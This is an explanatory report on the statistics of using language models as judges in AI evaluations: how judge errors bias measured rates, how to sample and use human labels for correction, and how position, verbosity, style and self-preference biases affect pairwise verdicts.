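# Reliable measurements from AI judges: improving the judge or correcting its results statistically

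## What a judge's score measures, and two ways to make it more accurate

Developers and outside testers evaluate a language model by giving it a large set of prompts and grading the responses. A short program can grade some responses, such as answers to a multiple-choice test. Safety evaluations, however, often require grading open text, for example to decide whether a reply would help someone commit a crime or whether an apparent refusal is a real one. People used to grade such text by hand, but now another language model often does it, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In this report, a judge, sometimes called an "autograder", is any language model or trained classifier that grades another model's output.

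A judge can grade responses pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise grading, the judge reads one response, usually with a rubric, and returns a label or a score. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a typical case in which the company wrote harmful queries, translated them into several languages to make thousands, and used another model to grade whether Grok correctly refused each one. In pairwise grading, the judge reads one question and two responses and picks the better response or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) treats pairwise grading as the natural choice for comparing models and pointwise grading as the natural choice for measuring one model's performance. For example, finding out how often a model complies with harmful requests calls for pointwise grading, because a win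 rate only shows how the model compares with another.

People use AI judges mainly because there are too many outputs to read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied attacks on models' safety training, one of which makes up to 10,000 attempts per harmful request. Judges also save a lot of money. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, three research assistants spent about four hours grading 48 answers on biology. A judge built on GPT-4.1 with a single rubric came at least as close to the experts' grades as the assistants did, using an estimated less than a thousandth of the time and money. The pilot was small, however, and the assistants were not biologists. According to the report, judges' scores have correlated poorly with experts' scores in specialised fields.

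A second reason is consistency, since one judge can apply the same criteria to every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives both reasons in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). A judge can be consistently wrong, however, and the network also tells evaluators to validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

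### From single verdicts to a rate

A judge gives a verdict on each response or pair of responses. The published result of an evaluation is usually a total, such as the share of responses that the judge labelled harmful or correct. Verdicts and totals can go wrong separately, and much of this report depends on that distinction.

The true rate, θ, is the share of outputs that have the property being measured according to a reference standard, usually human labelling. Researchers have to choose that standard. For example, the labellers for Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A stricter standard would give a lower θ for the same responses, and no statistical method can determine which standard is right.

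The raw rate, p, is the share of outputs that the judge labels as having the property. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the judge's errors with two more numbers. Sensitivity, q1, is the share the judge labels correctly among outputs that have the property, and specificity, q0, is the share it labels correctly among outputs that don't.

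Take harmfulness as the property. The judge's flags then come from two groups of responses. A share θ of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction q1 of it. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of it. Adding the two gives the raw rate:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose a model gives 2,000 responses, of which 10% are truly harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

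| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly harmless | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 250 | 1,750 | 2,000 |

The raw rate is 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%, which is a quarter higher than the true rate of 10%. The judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in twenty, but harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so these errors add 90 flags, more than a third of the total. The judge misses a larger share of the harmful responses, one in five, but because there are so few of them, this removes only 40 flags.

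Grading more responses does not close the gap. With 2,000 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate runs from about 11.1% to 13.9%, which already excludes the true 10%. With 200,000 responses, it runs from about 12.4% to 12.6%. The extra data shrink the sampling error, so the evaluator becomes more certain of the wrong number. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, running 10,000 simulations of 1,000 graded responses at each of 21 true rates. The intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those 21 rates.

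### Right totals from wrong verdicts

Those exceptions occur when the judge's errors cancel or nearly cancel. Missed harmful responses lower the raw rate and false alarms raise it, so the raw rate is correct when the two are equal in number. By Lee and colleagues' formula, this happens at a true rate of θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.75 for their simulated judge and 0.05/0.25, or 0.20, for the judge in the table. Below that rate the raw rate is too high, and above it too low. If 400 of the 2,000 responses were harmful, the judge in the table would miss 80 of them and wrongly flag 80 others, for a raw rate of 20%. That rate would be correct even though 160 verdicts were wrong, which is more than the 130 wrong verdicts at a true rate of 10%, where the raw rate was incorrect.

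A far worse judge can also report the correct rate by chance. Suppose a judge ignores the text and flags a tenth of all responses at random. If 200 of 2,000 responses are harmful, it flags about 20 of the harmful ones and 180 of the harmless ones, so its raw rate is 10%, the same as the true rate. An evaluator who checked only the total would think the judge was excellent. But if another model's true rate were 30%, the judge would still report 10%.

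Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, exposes such a judge. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The random judge has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.90, so its J is 0, the value for a useless judge. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and the judge in the table has 0.75. (A negative J means that the judge is wrong more often than chance, and reversing its verdicts would improve them.) The formula for the raw rate shows why J matters, once its terms are in a different order:

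p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

As Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, J is the slope of the line when the raw rate is plotted against the true rate. If two models have true harmful rates of 10% and 20%, and the judge in the table errs at the same rates on both, it gives them raw rates of 12.5% and 20%. The difference between the models shrinks from 10 points to 7.5.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J when the property is rare. A judge that passes everything is 90% accurate on the responses in the table, but its J is 0. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violated a safety policy. Judge B was right on 90% of the responses and judge A on 85%, but A caught 76% of the violations and B only 57%. A's J was 0.61 and B's was 0.49, so Collot and colleagues chose A. Their counts also imply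 that A's raw rate was 19.6% and B's was 11.6%, which puts A further from the true rate. A still suits their purpose, which is to compare models, because J measures how much of a true difference between models remains in the raw rates. A judge's false alarms can inflate every model's rate and still leave the differences between models fairly clear. Without correction, though, A would be a bad choice for measuring the rate of a single model.

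All of this also applies to pairwise grading. Fiedler shows that the same formula holds for win rates, where θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer model A. If people prefer A 60% of the time and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer, the judge's win rate for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, which is closer to a tie than the 60% from people.

### Where the errors come from

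Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a judge is wrong, but not why. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether disagreement between judges and people is random or follows a consistent pattern. The distinction matters for numerical scores because random errors tend to average out over many responses, while the error of a judge that scores everything two points too high does not. But even random errors can bias a rate. If a judge gives the wrong verdict one time in ten at random, a true rate of 10% becomes a raw rate of 18%.

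A judge's biases are consistent patterns in its judgments, and four of them are common. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of answers to isolate each one. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties, so any consistent preference reveals a bias.

- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its place: the judge sees the same answer twice, as A and as B, and picks A.
- Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its length: the judge picks a padded version, almost three times as long, over an original with the same facts.
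- Style bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its formatting: the judge picks the version with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose.
- Self-preference bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its origin in the judge's own model: two answers are equally good, and the judge picks the one that its own model wrote.

The last is the hardest to isolate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they serve as judges. But two models rarely write equally good answers, so, as Soumik concedes, a judge that prefers its own model's answer may be responding to a real difference in quality.

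Ties are a clean test for bias, but in practice a bias does harm when it leads a judge to choose a worse answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one had typeset equations and step headings and the correct one was plain text, so a judge that preferred the formatted answer was clearly mistaken. Position bias requires two answers, but the other three biases can also affect pointwise grading. They matter for estimating rates because they can make a judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on which model wrote the responses. Schwinn and colleagues warn that in safety work, a model may look robust only because its style of response leads the judge to miss harmful content.

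### Improving verdicts or correcting totals

Debiasing a judge means changing its prompt or procedure to try to improve its individual verdicts. Yin and colleagues, for instance, warn the judge about a bias before it grades, or have it criticise its first verdict and then decide again. One of Soumik's procedures shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie unless the two verdicts agree.

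Better verdicts are useful whenever each verdict is used separately. Yin and colleagues note that developers use judges in reward modelling, training a model to score answers so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. A judge that labels examples for this purpose passes its mistakes on to the model trained on them. Mistakes also matter in filtering. If a developer used the judge in the table to remove harmful responses from a training set, 40 harmful responses would stay in and 90 harmless ones would be removed.

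Some attacks on safety training also work by selection, so even a small error rate in the judge distorts the results. Best-of-N, the attack with up to 10,000 attempts, keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. An evaluator who counts one flagged response as a successful attack would then record a false success.

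The other route, statistical correction, leaves the verdicts as they are and adjusts the totals computed from them. People grade a sample of the same kind of output that the judge grades, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods. With good estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can recover the true 10% from the raw 12.5%. Lee and colleagues argue that the error bars must also include the uncertainty from the limited number of human labels, which the interval around the raw rate leaves out. Correction may be all an evaluator needs to publish the share of harmful responses, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are the 90 false alarms and which are the 40 misses.

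Making a judge's verdicts more accurate often makes its totals more accurate too, but not always. Suppose a new prompt raises the sensitivity of the judge in the table from 0.80 to 0.95 and leaves its specificity at 0.95. The judge now misses 10 harmful responses instead of 40, so its wrong verdicts fall from 130 to 100. But it still flags 90 harmless responses, and fewer misses now offset those false alarms in the total. The raw rate therefore rises from 12.5% to 14%, further from the true rate of 10%. Without human labels, the evaluator would see only that the rate had risen and could not tell whether the new prompt had helped.

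## Collecting human labels and checking the judge against them

Improving a judge and correcting its totals both require a human-labelled sample, which is a set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. Collecting and using this sample takes four steps: writing the labelling standard, drawing outputs at random, having people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and comparing their labels with the judge's.

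The labeling standard comes first because it defines the true rate. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built judges that read transcripts of AI agents working on benchmark tasks and look for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer the agent could look up. For each type of flaw, the researchers wrote a rubric with a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that changes whether agents pass). They based the first version of each judge's prompt on the same rubric, so people and judges started with the same criteria. The human reviewers settled ambiguous cases together.

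The next step is to draw outputs at random for people to label. An evaluator who picks them by eye may favour suspicious or borderline ones, where the judge's errors are not typical. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces the free software package evalstats and advises drawing separately for each condition, meaning each model or prompt under comparison. If several models answered the same prompts, people should label every model's response to each prompt drawn.

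Labellers should not see the judge's verdicts, because they tend to adopt them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people tagged quotes from community discussions with themes, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those people often accepted the suggestions, which significantly changed the labels. Scoring the model against those labels significantly raised its measured performance, although the model was the same. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident.

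The drawback of blind labelling is that people miss things. Mohl and colleagues let reviewers see the judges' outputs when grading the final test set, and some of the flaws were difficult or impossible for reviewers to find unaided. Agreement measured this way probably overstates how good the judges are. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text classification in several languages, describes a compromise in which annotators see the model's labels only after recording their own. The model caught some examples that people had overlooked. An evaluator who does this should keep the first labels, because if people revisit only the outputs on which they and the judge disagree, every yes-or-no label they change will then match the judge's, and agreement can only rise.

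Suppose people label 200 responses drawn at random from the 2,000 in the earlier example, and the sample happens to have the same proportions as the full set. It contains 20 harmful responses, of which the judge flagged 16, and 180 harmless ones, of which it passed 171. The judge's sensitivity is therefore 0.80 and its specificity 0.95. The 95% interval for specificity is about 0.91 to 0.97, but the interval for sensitivity is wider, from 0.58 to 0.92, because it is based on only 20 responses.

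### Keeping tuning data separate

An evaluator can also use labelled outputs to improve the judge's prompt, by reading the cases where the judge and people differ and rewriting the instructions. Those outputs then no longer give a fair estimate of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 labelled outputs, and on only 8 after several rewrites. Some of the improvement will carry over to new outputs, but some only fits the quirks of those 100. The judge might be wrong on 14% of new outputs, so a correction based on 8% would be too small.

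Arawjo counts even informal changes as cheating, such as adjusting the prompt after glancing at disagreements, and compares them to p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). Choosing the best of several judges on the same labels causes a similar problem, since the winner's score is partly due to luck on those outputs.

The solution is to split the data at random before looking at it, or to tune the judge on outputs from a pilot. Mohl and colleagues used 770 human reviews of transcripts for development, froze the judges, and then tested them on another 742. Two benchmarks appeared in both sets, but with different tasks. Because real flaws were rare, the researchers also planted artificial ones in the development data, but not in the test data. If a frozen judge does badly in its test, the evaluator can improve it but must then test it on fresh labels.

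### Which outputs to label

When the property is rare, a random sample contains few examples of it. Only people's labels reveal which responses are harmful, so at a true rate of 10% an evaluator has to label about 500 responses to find 50 harmful ones. The evaluator can instead use the judge's verdicts to choose what to label, but this choice determines which error rates the sample can estimate. In the table below, judge-positives are outputs the judge flags, judge-negatives are outputs it passes, and precision is the share of flags that are right.

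| Outputs that people label | What the sample can estimate |
|---|---|
| Fully random | True rate, sensitivity, specificity and precision |
| Equal numbers of judge-positives and judge-negatives | Precision, and the share of passed outputs that the judge missed; with weighting, also the true rate, sensitivity and specificity |
| Judge-positives only | Precision, and a minimum for the true rate |

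Labelling equal numbers of flagged and passed responses distorts estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity unless the labels are weighted. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 250 responses and passed 1,750. If people label 100 from each group, they will find about 64 harmful responses among the flagged ones and 2 among the passed ones. Without weights, sensitivity is 64/66, or 0.97, and specificity is 98/134, or 0.73. Both are badly wrong because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only an eighth of the full set. Each flagged response in the sample represents 2.5 responses in the full set, and each passed response represents 17.5. Weighting the labels by these numbers gives a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.95, close to the true values.

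The same mistake occurs in medicine. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulates checks on algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a condition. Ignoring that positives and negatives were checked at different rates overstated sensitivity by 0.129 and understated specificity by 0.381. Accounting for the sampling design removed nearly all of this bias. But sensitivity estimates were again biased, this time downward, when the chance of checking a patient also depended on whether the patient really had the condition, so patients still have to be sampled at random within each group.

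But weighting can't make up for having too few labels. The sensitivity of 0.82 depends on two missed responses. If the sample had happened to include five, the estimate would have been 0.65. For this judge, labeling equal numbers from each verdict estimates sensitivity slightly less precisely than a random sample of the same size (a standard error of about 0.10 against 0.09), because fewer labels go to the passed responses, where the misses are. It estimates specificity much more precisely.

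An evaluator who wants to know how well the judge does at each level of its scale can sample equal numbers of items from each level. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this for that purpose and cautions that its agreement figures describe the judges on that sample, not on the benchmark's raw output. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also samples by verdict, and it omits accuracy because that figure would mostly reflect the sampling choices.

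Labelling the same number of answers from each group can give a less accurate estimate of a single overall rate than labelling each group in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated human checks of 200 answers. The estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers and 2.46 with proportional numbers.

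Labelling only the responses the judge flags finds harmful responses with the least effort, and at least one safety study has checked its judge this way. However, these labels cannot reveal harmful responses that the judge missed. In the example, people who checked all 250 flagged responses would confirm that 160 were harmful, so the true rate is at least 8%. The labels would be the same whether the judge missed 40 other harmful responses, which would make its sensitivity 0.80, or 400, which would make it 0.29.

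Samples chosen for some other reason, for example because they looked suspicious, are harder to correct for because nobody knows the right weights. Arawjo ran nine standard statistical tests, each with a correction for judge error, on simulated data with no real differences. Each test should find a false difference about 5% of the time. When the samples to label were chosen at random, the highest rate in any setting was 12.5%. When they were not, the average rates stayed between 4.7% and 6.3%, but one test reached 59% in its worst setting.

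### Why high agreement does not make raw scores safe

Researchers often sum up the comparison between judge and people in one agreement figure, and if it is high, they analyse the judge's raw scores as though people had given them. A common figure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the judge and people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often the judge and people use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and values above 0.80 as "almost perfect".

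Kappa doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose two models each give 100 responses, 50 of them harmful, and two judges grade them all.

| Judge | Model | Truly harmful | Missed | False alarms | Flagged by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | A | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Balanced errors | B | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| One-sided errors | A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One-sided errors | B | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

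Each judge agrees with people on 180 of the 200 responses, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.80 for both judges. But the judge with one-sided errors makes model B look far more harmful than model A. A standard test on its verdicts gives a p-value of about 0.004, so an evaluator would confidently report a difference that does not exist.

To study how often this happens, Arawjo simulated human scores with no true difference between groups, added bias and random noise to produce a judge's scores, and ran standard tests on the raw results. On Likert scores (ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5), false positives peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, and returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the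 time.

The peak comes at high agreement because reducing the noise in a judge's scores raises agreement and also makes the same bias easier for the test to detect. Agreement has to be nearly perfect before it rules out a large bias.

The exact percentages depend on how much bias Arawjo simulated and on that bias differing between groups, because an equal shift in every group's scores would cancel out in a comparison. The standard binary simulations also assumed that about half of the outputs were positive, so the 37% is not a forecast for a safety evaluation in which 2% of responses are harmful.

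Real judges can produce the same problem. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and averaged their scores. Scores from trained human raters did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). On 30 essays per topic, the judges' average agreed substantially with the human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66). Yet the raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points. After a correction based on the human-scored essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, reports that labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases.

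Perfect agreement on a small sample is weak evidence that the judge makes no errors. A judge that is wrong on one output in 20 has a 21% chance of matching the human labels on all 30 outputs in a sample. The correction would then treat the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items per condition to the labelled data, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

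### How many labels to collect

As rules of thumb, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets a minimum of 15, below which evalstats reports no corrected results. The minimum is based loosely on Arawjo's simulations, in which controlling false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences was hardest at a sample size of 15. It also draws on earlier work on prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall result.

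A refinement called PPI++ also weights the judge by how useful it is. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that when labels are scarce, PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that even with unlimited judge verdicts, the method relies heavily on the small labelled sample, because it estimates both the weight and the correction from it. evalstats handles this by blending the estimated weight with a steadier value. With n labels, the estimate counts for n/(n + 20) of the blend, or 60% at 30 labels, which fits the aim of 30.

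Neither number is enough for rare harms. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, and the evaluator then learns nothing about the judge's sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues calculated that people would have to grade about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. They assumed that reviewers catch 80% of flaws, so at that rate each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one.

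An evaluator who has human labels for a random sample can also ignore the judge and analyse those labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* finds that even 100 human annotations control false positives better than sophisticated corrections do. In Arawjo's results on the essay data, the two approaches did equally well, with false findings in 3.7% of repeated draws for both corrected judge scores and human scores alone. Correction is worthwhile only if the judge's verdicts add precision, since the human labels already protect against the judge's bias.

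### When people disagree or are wrong

All of these calculations treat the human labels as the truth. But people have a sensitivity and specificity too, and Choi and colleagues show that their errors distort a rate in the same way as a judge's. Call the labellers' sensitivity h1 and their specificity h0. The share of outputs that they label harmful is then

r = θ·h1 + (1 − θ)(1 − h0)

Suppose labellers recognise 90% of harmful responses and wrongly label 2% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true rate is 10%, they will report 10.8%, which is a small error. If the true rate is 1%, they will report 2.9%, almost three times too many. An evaluator who knows h1 and h0 can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

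θ = (r − (1 − h0))/(h1 + h0 − 1)

In the 10% case, this gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88, or 10%. To estimate h1 and h0, experts can determine the correct label for a subset of outputs. The size of that subset limits the precision of the result, however many other outputs people label. If the labellers' error rates are unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to identify the true rate.

Human errors also distort estimates of the judge's accuracy. With the same labellers and a true rate of 10%, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of only 0.83, because it would rightly pass the harmless responses that people had labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues show how to correct the judge's error rates as well, provided that people and the judge make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes may not be independent if the same cleverly disguised responses fool both. People and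 the judge would then agree on the wrong labels, making the judge look more accurate than it is.

People and judges can disagree without either being wrong, because some items have more than one reasonable label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, called rating indeterminacy. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural context. A labeller who must answer yes or no has to pick one even if both seem reasonable, and people and judges may pick differently. The researchers recommend letting labellers select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both apply.

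In one set of simulations, a decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. But one rating with a "maybe" option worked as well as three without it.

The usual agreement measures can also rank the wrong judge first. In a study of online comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge with the best conventional agreement was up to 34% worse than the best alternative at matching people's decisions on which comments to suppress. That result depends on how many of the raters who did not choose "toxic" are assumed to have considered it a reasonable answer. When the researchers assumed that none did, the judge with the best conventional agreement was also the best at matching those decisions.

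Simple rating mistakes had less effect on which judge ranked first, but significantly affected the estimated share of toxic outputs, especially when the mistakes were mostly in one direction, so human error is a bigger concern when measuring a rate than when choosing a judge. Arawjo advises against using a judge where people would not reach substantial agreement, and recommends labelling everything by hand or with a trusted automated measure. Hand labelling removes the judge's errors, but the evaluator still has to decide how to count outputs on which people reasonably differ.

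## Changing the judge's prompt and procedure

With a human-labelled sample, an evaluator can test whether a change to the judge brings its verdicts closer to people's. The common changes need no training and alter the judge's input, how many times the evaluator calls it per item, or which model is used as the judge. The cost depends mostly on the number of calls.

| Change | Calls per item | Main target |
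|---|---|---|
| Scoring rubric | 1 | Vague standards |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1, with a longer output | Hasty verdicts, style bias |
| Warning about a named bias | 1 | The named bias |
| Judge from another model family | 1 | Self-preference bias |
| Both orders | 2 | Position bias |
| Rubric and reasoning, in both orders | 2 | Several biases at once |
| Self-criticism | 3 | A named bias, or any bias |

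Soumik compared nine procedures, including a plain prompt, on five judges. The tests used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human preferences, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other only superficially attractive. Soumik ran them between April and June 2025, so the judges are now old models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some from early 2026, but they switched off the models' built-in reasoning. They also measured biases and did not test most of these fixes.

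### How large the biases are

Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer with a given feature, minus the share on which it picks the other answer. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the answer with the feature scores 1. The table shows the scores for style and verbosity. Its last column gives verbosity bias when the judge works through a rubric, reasons before choosing, and compares the answers in both orders.

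| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | Verbosity bias, plain prompt | Verbosity bias, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Style bias is the largest bias for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, where verbosity bias is slightly larger. Formatting might really make answers easier to read, so two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only about half of the pairs, but these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 40 points. The bias also depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred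 formatting in answers to mathematical and factual questions, but had no preference in creative writing.

Soumik's verbosity test included a control in which the longer answer was better, because the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can recognise useful length, but three of them also rewarded padding.

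Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. Across ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn against generalising from this, since they used a single prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger preference for length in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles, and their four judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of decided comparisons. This fell to about 57% when the models had to rewrite their summaries to a fixed length. Neither study shows how much of a preference for length is a mistake, because longer answers are sometimes better. Soumik's padded pairs do show this, but only for length added by padding.

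Soumik's test found little position bias, with no judge above 0.04, but the two answers in that test were identical, and a judge free to declare a tie may simply have noticed this. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of differing answers from MT-Bench. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.125, so one slot won 62.5% of the time and the other 37.5%, which is a bias of 0.25 on Soumik's scale.

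The size of the bias depends on the data as much as on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. But when it compared pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same slot in both orders for 795 pairs, and that slot was the second in 794 of them.

The layout of the prompt also affects position bias. Zarei and colleagues made their judges pick a winner between summaries of about equal length, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. A position bias measured with one prompt template therefore does little to predict the bias with another.

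### Showing the pair in both orders

To remove position bias, the evaluator can ask the judge in both orders and record a tie unless the two verdicts agree, which is Soumik's tie rule. The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the benchmark's labels under this and other procedures.

| Judge | Benchmark | Plain | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
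| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
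| GPT-4o | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Asking in both orders raised agreement a little on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The tie rule, which records a tie when the two orders give different answers, explains both results. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 140 of 200 LLMBar pairs, wrong in both on 20, and gives different answers on 40. Asking once, in a random order, would get about half of those 40 right, for a total of about 160, or 80%. The tie rule turns all 40 into ties, which count as wrong because LLMBar has no ties among its correct answers. Accuracy falls to 70% even though the judge is no worse, because the rule discards about 20 correct verdicts along with about 20 wrong ones.

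On MT-Bench, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so a judge that never declares a tie can agree with them on at most 303 pairs (76%). With the plain prompt, four of the five judges each declared a tie on only 12 to 17 pairs. The extra ties are often correct on MT-Bench.

When only a total is needed, the evaluator can avoid the problem by counting a tie as half a win for each model. This restores the 80% in the LLMBar example. It is the same as averaging the results of the two orders, so the total no longer depends on which model came first. The evaluator can also ask once per pair and choose the order at random, which takes half as many judge calls. The effect of order still balances out over many pairs, but the result is noisier and doesn't show how often the judge's verdict changes with the order.

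Balancing the order of the answers removes the advantage of either position, but it does not recover the information lost when the judge chooses by position. Suppose people prefer model A on 70% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them except on a random 40% of pairs, where it always picks the first answer. Counting both orders splits those pairs evenly between the models, so A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%, and the models still look closer than they are.

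Such a large share of reversals is plausible. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four open model families and found that 55% of verdicts named a different winner after the order of the answers was swapped. Random error alone can't explain this, so the order itself must be influencing the judges. If a judge picked the better answer with probability q in each order, independently, the two verdicts would differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

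Repeating the same question doesn't reduce position bias either. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated a run (a reliability of 0.992), yet it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges. A majority vote over repeated calls with the answers in the same order would mostly reproduce the bias.

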